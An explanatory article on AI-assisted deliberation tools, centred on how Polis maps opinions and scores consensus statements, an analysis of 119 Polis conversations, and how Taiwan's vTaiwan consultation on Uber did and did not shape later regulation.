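# AI-assisted deliberation platforms and their record in breaking political deadlock

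## What AI-assisted deliberation is and what breaking a deadlock requires

Deliberation means weighing reasons, and other people's views, before judging a public question. In AI-assisted deliberation, software helps a large or scattered group do this. It collects people's views, sorts or summarises them, looks for positions that opposing sides could both accept, and produces a result for the body that decides. Some of the software uses fairly simple statistics, as does Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on one another's short statements. Newer systems use language models, AI systems that read, summarise and write prose. One example is the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind that drafts statements a divided group might endorse.

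Much of the interest in using these tools to break political deadlock comes from Taiwan, where a process called vTaiwan took the results of Polis votes into government. A deadlock is a public decision that has stalled because the parties who must agree to it, or who can block it, disagree. To break one, opposing sides have to accept terms reached through the process, an authority has to adopt them, and they have to last.

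Finding agreement, changing minds and changing a decision are separate outcomes, though writing on the subject often conflates them. A group can discover that it agreed all along without anyone changing their mind, people can change their minds and still disagree, and a council can ignore a unanimous recommendation.

### The stages of a process, and where AI comes in

In a process of this kind, a body called the convener chooses the question, recruits participants and collects their views. A person or program then looks for agreement, and participants reconsider in light of what others have said. The convener receives the result and hands it to an authority, which decides.

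The broadest inventory of what AI does in a deliberative process is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, published in 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries. Its chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* sorts AI tools into nine kinds of use.

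| Use | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information development | Drafts and adapts text, images and video | Swindon council in England turns technical documents into easy-to-read versions |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | The Conference on the Future of Europe accepted input in 24 languages |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and text into speech | Lugano, in Switzerland, gathered about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles |
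| Virtual assistance | Answers questions about the process | Bogotá runs a chatbot that residents can reach on WhatsApp |
| Sense-making | Groups and summarises large amounts of text | Cambridge, in England, analysed comments on a neighbourhood design code |
| Moderation | Filters spam, abuse and fake contributions | The Slovak president's office screened its social media accounts |
| Facilitation | Manages turns in live discussion and brings out common ground | An online deliberation for the Chilean Senate used an automated facilitator |
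| Simulation | Pictures the likely results of a policy | Helsinki residents explored new uses for three streets |
| Participation architecture | Structures a whole online space around constructive exchange | More than 18,000 people in Finland took part in a national Polis consultation |

These tools affect recruitment less than any other stage. A convener can let anyone take part or use sortition, which is selection by lot, usually adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. Organisers use sortition to choose the residents in a citizens' assembly, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. For a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and ended with a panel of 30. Translation and plain-language documents may persuade more people to reply to such a letter, but selecting participants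 is not among the nine uses.

AI does much more once the views come in. France's national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform. By the OECD's figures, even a British consultation with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Sense-making tools are meant to reduce this work, which probably explains why they are so common. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from a German foundation on the same 50 cases, counts 15 uses of sense-making, nine of virtual assistance and eight of translation. The other six kinds account for the remaining 18.

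Sorting comments by theme doesn't necessarily reveal where people agree. A summary may show an official that 4,000 people wrote about parking without identifying a parking rule that both shopkeepers and cyclists would tolerate. Facilitation and participation architecture come closest to finding such agreement, and together they account for at most seven of the 50 cases by the foundation's count.

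Many consultations skip the next stage, in which people reconsider their views. Residents send in a comment and hear nothing more, so by the definition above they have not deliberated, however good the software that reads the comments. Other designs include this stage. In Chile in 2021, 514 people met online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, with an automated facilitator that shared out speaking time. Austria's 2022 climate assembly put its draft recommendations on Polis, where about 6,000 people responded. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. This gives people a presence in more decisions than they have time for, but it is an open question whether anyone has then weighed anything, and the platform's developers accept that its failure modes are poorly understood.

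At the handover, transcription and summarising tools help staff write the report. Facilitators of a Belgian citizens' panel used speech-to-text software for this in 2023 and spent much less time on notes.

An authority then makes the decision, and the tools have little to offer at this stage. The OECD found agreement in the research it reviewed that AI cannot repair the weak link between public participation and decisions. Several theorists would not want AI to do so. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a machine-made picture of public opinion should guide decisions but never bind anyone, because there is no single "will of the people" for software to detect and the result depends on design choices.

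The 50 cases only show examples of practice. The OECD's researchers found them through desk research and warn that the findings do not generalise. Most of the governments involved were running pilots or one-off projects.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The usual reason for using AI in deliberation is to let more people take part. The argument starts from what the American political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Public consultation ought to offer mass participation, political equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and real deliberation. Fishkin claims that familiar institutions can deliver any two of these, but that doing so tends to undermine the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each pairing.

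- Large-scale voting combines participation with equality. It does not supply deliberation: one vote among millions hardly ever changes the outcome, so a voter has little reason to study the question.
- Online discussion forums combine participation with deliberation. They lose equality, because access is uneven and organised interests can dominate.
- Fishkin's own invention, the Deliberative Poll, combines equality with deliberation. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers again. Nearly everyone else in the country stays at home.

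In that last case, the main limits on the number of participants are staff and money. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) puts the typical citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people and even well-funded Deliberative Polls at a few hundred. Practitioners recommend discussion groups of six to eight. With one facilitator for each group of eight, 10,000 participants would need 1,250 facilitators.

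Enríquez and colleagues think that AI can loosen the constraint because it can, at little extra cost per person, prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, summarise and cluster what thousands of them write, and keep the exchange civil. They seem right about cost, but it is less clear that deliberation increases with the number of participants. A language model that summarises 30,000 responses lets an official hear from 30,000 people, but those people don't hear from one another unless the platform sends the summary back to them and asks them to think again. Tessler and colleagues make a related criticism of Polis and similar platforms, where voting on separate short statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views. Equality isn't guaranteed either, since an online process that is easy to join still attracts those who care enough to join it.

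The trilemma also leaves out power. A process could satisfy all three demands and get nowhere, because somebody with a veto dislikes the result.

### Why decisions stall

*Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, edited by Mansbridge and Martin (2013), reports the findings of an American Political Science Association task force on political stalemate. The obstacles it describes fall into three groups, and better information about what people think affects each very differently.

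Sometimes the sides in a deadlock do not know what they agree on. Negotiators tend to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. This error, known as fixed-pie bias, can keep up to 60% of participants from seeing gains available to both sides. Negotiators also overestimate their chances of winning outright, so they refuse deals they should take. Enríquez and colleagues note that ordinary partisans, too, systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Opinion mapping suits this kind of deadlock best, because showing people agreement they had not noticed may be enough to break it.

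In other cases, the sides understand each other well but disagree about facts or values. A map of opinion will describe such a dispute accurately but not resolve it. For disputed facts, the task force recommends joint fact-finding or experts whom both sides trust. Where priorities differ, it recommends linking several issues so that each side can concede what it cares less about in exchange for what it cares more about. Opinion data can help negotiators find these trades. If the whole question is a conflict of values, only a change of mind or a vote will settle it, and changing minds requires deliberation, which involves much more than learning what others think.

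The hardest deadlocks involve a party that has both the power to block and a reason to. The American system has many veto points, places where a minority can stop a bill, and in a closely divided Congress the party out of power often gains more from the government's failure than from a share in its success. During the fight over President Clinton's health reform in the 1990s, Republican strategists concluded that killing the bill would serve them best at the next election, and they urged legislators to reject any bipartisan alternative as well. A statement of common ground would not have helped, because they wanted to avoid finding any. Mansbridge and Martin are explicit that negotiation works only where some zone of possible agreement exists and the participants truly want a deal. Changing the consequences of blocking can move a blocker. A penalty default does this by setting an outcome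 that every side dislikes and that takes effect if they miss a deadline. A convener with legal authority can impose one, but a website cannot. Published evidence of broad public agreement might also make blocking more damaging to the party that does it, but only if voters notice the evidence and punish that party.

Even where ignorance is the problem, the information has to reach the people who decide. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to consult a dashboard of their constituents' opinions. In one experiment 11% opened it, and in the other 2.3% did. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, had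 more success with a survey that gave state legislators accurate information about the other party's voters. The legislators' own support for undemocratic practices fell. Delivery may explain part of the difference, since legislators saw the facts while taking the survey but had to visit the dashboard to find them. It cannot explain all of it, because the few who did visit showed no measurable improvement. The two teams also measured different things, and neither tested whether a stalled bill moved.

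These deadlocks can look alike from outside, because a party that blocks for advantage will usually say it is acting on principle. One rough test is to show the party terms that its own supporters accept. If it still refuses, more information about what people think is unlikely to end the deadlock.

### Five questions for any case

Many consultations produce high approval figures and grateful participants, but these don't show that a deadlock was broken. The Deschutes assembly adopted 23 recommendations, with approval above 77%, but it was asked for priorities on youth homelessness rather than to settle a particular decision on which opposing parties were stuck. Five questions distinguish a useful consultation of that kind from one that broke a deadlock.

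1. Was a named decision stalled? There should be a bill, rule, budget or plan that people can point to, along with the parties who were holding it up. A topic on which the public merely disagrees does not qualify.

2. Did opposing sides accept the terms? Participants who lean towards one side are not the same as the organisations that speak for it. A taxi driver may endorse a compromise online while the taxi association goes on fighting it. The terms also need enough content to decide something, since almost everyone can agree that roads should be safe.

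3. Did an authority adopt them? Adoption means a law, a regulation, a budget line or some other official act, and a minister's warm words fall short of it. The public has low expectations on this point. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one person in three thought that their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation.

4. Did they last? In a two-party system a new majority may undo what the old one passed. Mansbridge and Martin report that deals among several parties take longer to make but prove more stable, because the next government usually includes some of the parties that made them.

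5. Would the decision have moved anyway? This is the hardest to answer, and enthusiasts tend to skip it. An election, a court ruling or a scandal can free a stalled bill in the same month that a platform reports its results. Revel and Pénigaud warn of a worse possibility, that politicians will use such results to justify what they had already decided. Useful evidence includes the dates on which officials committed themselves, wording in the final text that appeared first in the process, and the fate of similar decisions that had no such process. Time makes the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues recount how American patients, doctors and advocates remade the rules for allocating donated kidneys through rounds of public consultation, with wide praise for the outcome. It took 20 years, and over 20 years a great deal else changes too.

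## How Polis maps opinions and finds shared statements

Polis dates from 2012, and more than a dozen other platforms now reuse its code or imitate its method. Its developers place it between surveys, which produce numbers but fix the questions in advance, and focus groups, which let people speak in their own words but are hard to generalise from. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe a process in which participants write most of the questions and the software analyses their answers for patterns.

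Polis analyzes only how people vote on statements, not what the statements mean, according to *Algorithms*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. The software therefore needed no adaptation for Chinese when Taiwan began using it.

### Short statements and a table of votes

A convener opens a conversation with a broad prompt and usually writes some opening statements, called seeds, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters, and Polis automatically records the author as agreeing. Participants can't reply to one another, which stops them from dragging the discussion off topic but also prevents them from exchanging arguments. Someone who disagrees with a statement can write a rival one but can't ask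 its author to explain.

Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. In a large conversation, most of the cells are empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement.

The next step needs a full table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 30 people agree with a statement and 10 disagree, the average is 0.5, and everyone who never saw it gets 0.5 in that column.

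Filling the gaps this way makes people who voted only a few times look more average than they are, because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for this, Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes, a threshold that the developers admit is somewhat arbitrary. It also multiplies everyone else's distance from the centre of the map by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on), so someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far out.

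### From the table to opinion groups

With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, which is too many to plot. Polis reduces the number with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which participants differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation. Each direction is a weighted combination of statements. In a dispute over a cycle lane, votes on lost parking, shop deliveries and children's safety might be correlated, and PCA would combine them into one axis running from opponents to supporters. Polis keeps two axes and plots every participant on them.

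A two-dimensional map can leave out much of the variation in how people vote. In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, the first axis captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Some of that was surely noise, but the rest may have included real disagreements that divided participants differently from the main one.

Polis then uses a method called k-means to look for opinion groups on the map. The software places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis does this in two rounds. The first sorts participants into 100 small clusters, mainly to make the display faster to update. The second combines those clusters into two to five groups.

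To choose among those four options, Polis calculates a silhouette coefficient for each, which measures how close people are to members of their own group compared with members of other groups. The display changes only after a new number of groups has scored best four times in a row, which keeps it from flickering as votes arrive. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* states that there is no single right way to find groups and that k-means can detect only limited kinds of pattern. The developers keep k-means because its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

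While participants vote, conveners can show them the whole map, a simpler display of a few statements, or nothing. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that this makes the purpose of Polis less clear. If people see the results as they vote, the results may influence their votes, which is a problem for a survey but could be welcome in a tool for building consensus. When Small and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had measured how much difference the display makes. Readers therefore can't tell from a finished Polis map whether participants agreed from the start or moved towards one another while voting.

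### How the software scores a statement

Once the groups exist, Polis uses them to answer two questions about each statement: which group does it set apart, and do all the groups accept it? Both answers start from an estimate of how likely a member of group g is to agree with statement s:

P(g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) ÷ (2 + all votes in g)

The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes an estimate of one half and keep a few early votes from pushing the estimate to 0 or 1. Passes count among "all votes", so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagree vote does.

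Representativeness compares the group with everyone outside it:

R(g, s) = P(g, s) ÷ P(everyone outside g, s)

A ratio of 3 means that members of the group are about three times as likely to agree as other participants. Polis makes the same calculation for disagreement. It then multiplies each ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a high ratio based on very few votes does not top the list. Polis describes a group by the statements its members are unusually likely to agree with or, if there are none, by those they are unusually likely to disagree with.

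Group-informed consensus multiplies the estimates for all the groups together:

C(s) = P(group 1, s) × P(group 2, s) × … × P(last group, s)

The 2021 paper calls this score "group-aware consensus", and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the same product under its present name.

An invented example shows the effect. One opinion group has 200 people and another has 100, and everyone votes on both statements.

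| Statement | Agree, group of 200 | Agree, group of 100 | Total agreeing | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 | 200 | 0.18 |
| B | 132 | 64 | 196 | 0.42 |

The estimates for A are 181/202 (about 0.90) and 21/102 (about 0.21). The estimates for B are 133/202 (about 0.66) and 65/102 (about 0.64). A has four more agree votes than B overall, but B's score is more than twice A's because both groups lean towards it. Representativeness for the larger group is about 4.4 on A and 1.03 on B, so A would help to explain how that group differs from the rest, and B would not.

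If all 100 people in the smaller group rejected a statement, its estimate there would be 1/102, which would keep its total score below 0.01 however popular it was elsewhere. The developers intended this, and the documentation describes the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, favouring statements with 70–80% support in every group. A group of 20 has the same influence on the product as a group of 2,000, which protects small groups but also gives an organised faction an incentive to form a group of its own.

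A high rank doesn't guarantee majority support. Revel and Pénigaud give an example for Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, and it also applies to Polis. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support another. Multiplying the percentages for each statement gives 0.08 and 0.105, so the second ranks higher even though most people in both parties don't support it. Scores also fall as the number of groups grows. With 70% agreement in every group, the score is 0.49 for two groups and 0.17 for five. Readers of a Polis report therefore need the percentages in each group as well as the ranking.

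The score also leaves out how much people care about each statement. Small and colleagues say Polis is poor at setting priorities, and they planned to let participants mark statements as important. Negotiators would need that information to find the trades that Mansbridge and Martin recommend.

### Which statement comes next

Because participants can't see everything, Polis has to choose what to show them. It draws the next statement at random, but gives some statements better odds than others. Each one's chance depends on its priority:

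priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

Here a and p are the smoothed shares of all voters who agreed and passed, and N is the number of votes so far. E, for extremity, is how far from the centre of the map a participant would be if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements that separate people along the map's two axes, and votes on those statements help most in placing a newcomer. The last term gives new statements extra weight, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen.

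The formula gives much higher priority to statements that people agree with than to ones they disagree with. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) calculates that when two equally extreme statements have ten votes each, one that everybody accepts has 121 times the priority of one that everybody rejects. At 30 votes each, the ratio is 961.

Passes affect a statement's priority even more. By the same formula, a statement whose first five voters all agree has 1,296 times the priority of one whose first five voters all pass, again at equal extremity. After a few early passes, Polis may rarely show a statement for a long time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passing as a likely sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a debate over whether expert statements also lose priority because they use technical language. In a dispute over facts,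 those may be the statements people most need to see.

A statement's consensus score depends on vote shares rather than vote totals, so showing the statement to more participants doesn't directly raise its score. Greater exposure does affect what participants think the conversation is about, and perhaps what they write next.

Not every conversation has used this formula. Before January 2018, all statements had an equal chance of appearing. Gelauff found that a bug made the odds roughly equal again from March 2025 to July 2026, so conveners who used Polis in that period ran a different process from the documented one.

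### Weak points in the mathematics

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, suggests that filling the empty cells with averages is crude and democratically troubling, because it attributes views to people who never expressed them. The consensus score counts only votes that people cast, which weakens the objection. But the averages still affect the score indirectly, because they help determine which group each person joins, and the score depends on the groups.

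The missing votes aren't random. Early arrivals never see later statements unless they come back, and the priority formula makes some statements more likely to be shown than others. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the correction moving participants outward on the map relies on an assumption that this uneven selection violates. They also found a bug that counted statements the convener had removed as if everyone had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

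Grossi also objects that PCA is not a method for yes-or-no data. It treats votes as distances, and the coding makes a pass the exact midpoint between agreement and disagreement. But people pass for other reasons, including bad wording, so a confusing statement can make its readers look more moderate than they are. PCA also keeps the two axes that lose the least information overall, regardless of whose opinions are lost. A small group whose main concern lies along a third axis may therefore appear near the middle of the map, which matters for the proportional representation of minorities.

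K-means has a similar weakness. It groups people to minimise the sum of squared distances between each person and their group's centre, which can be low even when a few people sit far from any centre. A shopkeeper who wants the cycle lane but opposes every other traffic measure may fit no group well, but Polis still assigns her to one and includes her votes in its average. Grossi points to newer clustering methods that build fairness to individuals or groups into the calculation.

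Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, criticize k-means for often producing groups of very uneven size. They tried a different method with a residents' committee that awards arts funding in Winterthur, Switzerland. They used PCA to map the members' votes on projects in two dimensions, then divided the map into six wedges of six or seven people each. This method is easy to explain and works for their purpose, which was to set up discussion tables. It would describe public opinion poorly, because it makes the groups nearly equal in size even when one camp has only a tenth of the participants.

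Polis's calculations don't measure whether a statement has any substance. "The council should treat everyone fairly" would score close to 1 in almost any town, while a proposal with a stated cost might divide every group. The priority formula increases the advantage of empty statements by showing agreeable statements more often. In the Uber consultation, both camps put safety first but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer. Both did, however, back a concrete demand for passenger insurance.

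It is unclear how often statements win broad agreement because they are vague. Gelauff found that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. This could be because the statements were vague, or because people mostly wrote sensible things. A convener can reduce the risk of vague consensus by seeding specific proposals and by asking whether each consensus statement would require anyone to act differently if it became policy.

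*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared Polis's summary with summaries from other algorithms. According to Gelauff, this was a randomised trial on a nationally representative sample, and participants felt better represented by a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by Polis's method.

### What 119 conversations reveal

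Until recently, most evidence about Polis came from single cases, often in reports by people who had helped to run them. For a study published in August 2026, Gelauff searched the web for public exports of Polis data and assembled usable records of 271 conversations. The main analysis covers 119 of them, which together contain 6.9 million votes. It excludes conversations with fewer than 100 voters, doubtful votes or no clear voting period.

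The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and voting lasted 11 days. The largest, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants. The sample includes only conversations with public data, and one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of them, so it is not a random sample of Polis use.

Gelauff studied how the developers, the convener and the participants each shape a result. The Polis exports list every vote with its time, along with each statement's final status and the final groups. They do not record when a convener approved or removed a statement, or what each participant saw. Gelauff had to infer this, treating a statement as available from the first vote by someone other than its author, and a visit as over once a participant had been inactive for an hour. Participants were identified by browser cookie, so anyone who cleared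 their cookies and returned counted as two people.

Polis's developers mainly influence how it groups participants. The software sorts them into two to five groups, so it will divide even a public that is close to unanimous. It reported two groups in three-quarters of the conversations. A headline about "two opinion groups" is therefore weak evidence of a divided public.

Gelauff also regrouped the final votes from scratch, using the software's own limits on the number of groups.

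| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

When Gelauff recalculated the groups, their number changed in 42 of the 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Polis updates its map continuously, and each update starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. The random numbers that start the process do not explain the changes, since repeated runs from different starting points gave identical results in 97.8% of cases. Gelauff could not reproduce the groups that Polis had reported because the exports leave out the intermediate steps. Gelauff notes that the recalculated groups are not necessarily better.

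This instability can change which statement wins. The documentation warns that group-informed consensus varies with the choice of groups. In the invented example, a statement C with 120 supporters in the group of 200 and 60 in the group of 100 would score 0.36, behind B's 0.42. The software might then split the smaller group into two groups of 50, with C's 60 supporters divided evenly between them and B's 64 divided into 50 and 14. B's score would fall to 0.19 and C's to 0.21, putting C ahead even though nobody had changed a vote.

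Gelauff sensibly advises conveners to do their own analysis after voting closes, when all the data is available. But this also lets a convener try several ways of grouping participants and publish the most convenient one. Announcing the method before the vote would reduce that temptation.

The study also tested Polis's rule of counting authors as agreeing with their own statements. Gelauff predicted authors' views from their other votes for the 6,980 statements where this was possible, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them, though such predictions are rough. On average, authors leaned more towards their own statements than towards the next one they voted on. Still, some people probably write statements to see how others react, and Polis counts them as supporters.

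Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting opened, and in the median conversation these made up about 18% of the final list. Seeds were more contentious than participants' statements: 70% of them won majority agreement, compared with 84% of the approved statements from participants. Gelauff can't determine why. Participants may write more agreeable statements, or they may copy the tone of the agreeable ones that the priority formula keeps showing them. The formula did not favour agreement during the 16 months of the bug, so data from that period could help separate these explanations.

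Conveners also decide which statements stay in a conversation. Under strict moderation, a new statement remains hidden until the convener approves it, while under the permissive setting it appears at once and the convener can remove it later. Polis does not tell participants whether their statements were accepted or rejected. About half of the conversations used the strict setting. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by voting pattern, conveners rejected about 17,000 of the 37,000 statements submitted. A few large conversations account for much of this total, and the rejection rate in a typical conversation was far lower.

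Conveners seem to use this discretion more to clear away muddled statements than to silence unpopular ones. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more participants passed on them. The rise in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. But the comparison leaves out statements that conveners rejected before anyone voted on them, which strict moderation allows.

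The conversations fell mostly into two kinds. In 48 of them, people voted on a median of 93% of the available statements, and in another 64, only 15%. The first kind was shorter, with a median of 85 statements compared with 208, yet people cast more votes in it on a first visit, 33 compared with 27. They spent the same time in both, just under four minutes. Perhaps people keep going when they can see the end, since the screen shows how many statements remain. Gelauff presents this as a hypothesis, because participants weren't randomly assigned to long or short lists.

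If the hypothesis is right, a short list of statements produces a more reliable map because it leaves fewer empty cells for the software to fill. But keeping the list short means the convener has to hold back much of what participants write, which conflicts with the developers' aim of moving control of the agenda away from the convener.

About 16% of participants submitted a statement, and fewer than half of those statements received a vote from anyone else. Only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for a second visit, though lost cookies may hide some returns. Most people therefore voted on the statements available when they arrived and never saw later ones.

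Participants spend seven or eight seconds on each vote and have no replies to read, so they have little chance to weigh anyone else's reasons. They did take about 10% longer when they disagreed with the majority, but this was only a brief hesitation. Polis can still find agreement because it needs only the opinions people already hold. A convener who also wants people to reconsider those opinions has to add another stage, such as the six weekends of meetings that Austria's climate assembly held alongside Polis.

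## How vTaiwan took online agreement into government, and what became law

vTaiwan added a stage of its own. After a Polis vote, the organisers held a live-streamed meeting where officials and the affected businesses responded to the results, and ministries then drafted rules. The process grew out of a protest against a government that had consulted too little.

In 2014 the Sunflower Movement, a protest by students and activists, occupied Taiwan's legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Programmers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of volunteers who build software for public use, ran the protest's communications. The ruling party did badly in that year's local elections, and in December a cabinet minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to a g0v hackathon. According to Participedia, she asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could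 discuss policy. Audrey Tang, a programmer who had worked on the protesters' network, joined the project and became a minister in 2016.

### From online vote to draft rule

vTaiwan divides its process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. A public agency proposed a dispute, normally one about digital technology, because the organisers accepted only issues on which most of the people affected were already online. They published background documents and opened a Polis conversation. The introduction to the Uber vote, preserved in vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants that the aim was to find views shared across different groups, not to count heads. It added that the organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond.

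The organisers then held the meeting, which they broadcast and transcribed. They were looking for broad agreement without requiring unanimity. In *vTaiwan*, Hsiao, Lin and colleagues call this rough consensus. Officials promised to adopt each agreed point or explain why they would not, but the promise was not legally binding.

Volunteers from g0v still ran vTaiwan in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Descriptions of vTaiwan sometimes make it sound more official than it was. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes a process run by a government unit, with agency staff required to attend. That description fits Join, the government's own platform, much better.

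### The Uber vote and the meeting

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013. The transport ministry soon decided that Uber was running an illegal taxi service, while Uber said it was a technology company matching drivers with passengers. Uber had been in the country for only two years when the vTaiwan vote opened in July 2015, although the European Democracy Hub describes the dispute as a six-year deadlock.

The question was whether UberX, whose drivers use their own cars, had to obey the same laws as taxis and rental firms. For *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng obtained the daily voting records, which cover 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants, but the voting records are better evidence.

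In the usual account, given by MIT Technology Review, voters split within days into a pro-Uber camp and an anti-Uber camp about twice its size. Members of both camps then wrote and refined statements to attract support from the other side. They finished with seven statements that almost everyone accepted, including calls for a fair regulatory regime, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to work with several fleets and platforms.

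According to the records, a moderator entered ten seed statements on 30 June, two weeks before official voting began. They included insurance for Uber drivers, local taxes for Uber and the right of drivers to work for different companies. The last is very close to one of the final seven. So at least some of the common ground came from the organisers, and participants agreed with it rather than proposing it themselves.

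The design also helped create the two camps. Moats and Tseng point out that the opening question invited a yes or a no. Polis found four opinion groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third, even though many statements drew support from both remaining groups. By the end, the statement with the most disagree votes was one calling on the government to suspend Uber without consulting citizens, which suggests that many people in the "anti-Uber" camp wanted Uber regulated rather than banned.

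The meeting took place on 27 August 2015. A transcript at archive.tw (2015) shows a moderator presenting six joint recommendations, not seven, and warning that some contradicted one another. The ministry and Uber then had 15 minutes each to respond, followed by Taiwan Taxi, the largest taxi company in Taipei, and the chairman of a taxi trade association.

Everyone found something to like in the results. Uber's representatives picked out the statements that called for new regulations. The ministry's official replied that the cities already had more taxis than they needed, that drivers averaged little more than NT$20,000 a month, and that Uber had never applied for a licence. A speaker for Taiwan Taxi asked whether selling marijuana through an app would also make it legal.

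The discussion afterwards was more productive. One participant asked which company provided the NT$20 million of insurance that Uber advertised. Uber's representatives could not say but agreed to send the policy to the minister's office. Their legal adviser indicated that professional licences and police checks for drivers were manageable, but that the requirement for new commercial vehicles was the real obstacle. Taiwan Taxi said it could match Uber's service if the government let it vary its fares. The association's chairman admitted he was sick of Uber but wanted to work with it inside the taxi system.

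These are first steps toward the trades that Mansbridge and Martin recommend. The Polis vote could not have produced them. It showed that people wanted passengers insured, but Uber's inability to name its insurer emerged only when the company was asked at an in-person meeting.

Still, the evening did not end in a deal. The moderator called it "stage zero", and Jaclyn Tsai closed with unanswered questions about Uber's income and its liability for accidents. Shareable reports firmer commitments, including one by Uber to encourage its drivers to register as taxi operators. In the transcript, however, Uber's adviser says it would be a shame if Taiwan only wanted another taxi company. Tang's attendance figure of 1,875 may include people who watched briefly or later, since speakers mention about a hundred people watching online at the start and nearly 200 near the end.

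### What became of the Uber rules

The government ratified the points of consensus on 23 May 2016. The first, which Tang quoted in an interview at archive.tw (2016), was that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal and need not be yellow, but only yellow taxis may pick people up in the street. From July, the ministry no longer required taxis booked by app to be yellow, and it allowed more expensive app-based services, provided they did not undercut ordinary taxis. The resulting category became known as the multi-purpose taxi.

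Uber kept its private drivers and did not join. The new administration of President Tsai Ing-wen had also devised three ways to move UberX drivers into legal alternatives, none of them part of the vTaiwan consensus. Tang doubted that any of them would work alone, because the app could keep running without a local company.

In December 2016, parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, which Fortune (2016) reported would be the highest in the world. Uber complained of "a rushed decision, taken without consultation" and stopped its service on 10 February 2017. FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017) reports that the company hoped this would reset its talks with the government.

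When Uber came back in April, its drivers all had to contract with a licensed car rental firm, pass a background check, hold a professional licence and carry commercial insurance that covered passengers. This met the 2015 demand for insurance, though in a way the consultation had not proposed. In *Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 drivers and found them more positive than negative about the rules, mainly because their work was now clearly legal.

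Taxi companies were less happy, because Uber's cars were still doing a taxi's job, often for a lower fare. In February 2019 the ministry proposed an amendment, soon known as the "Uber clause", that would let rental cars charge only by the hour or the day. About 95% of Uber's trips in rental cars took less than an hour.

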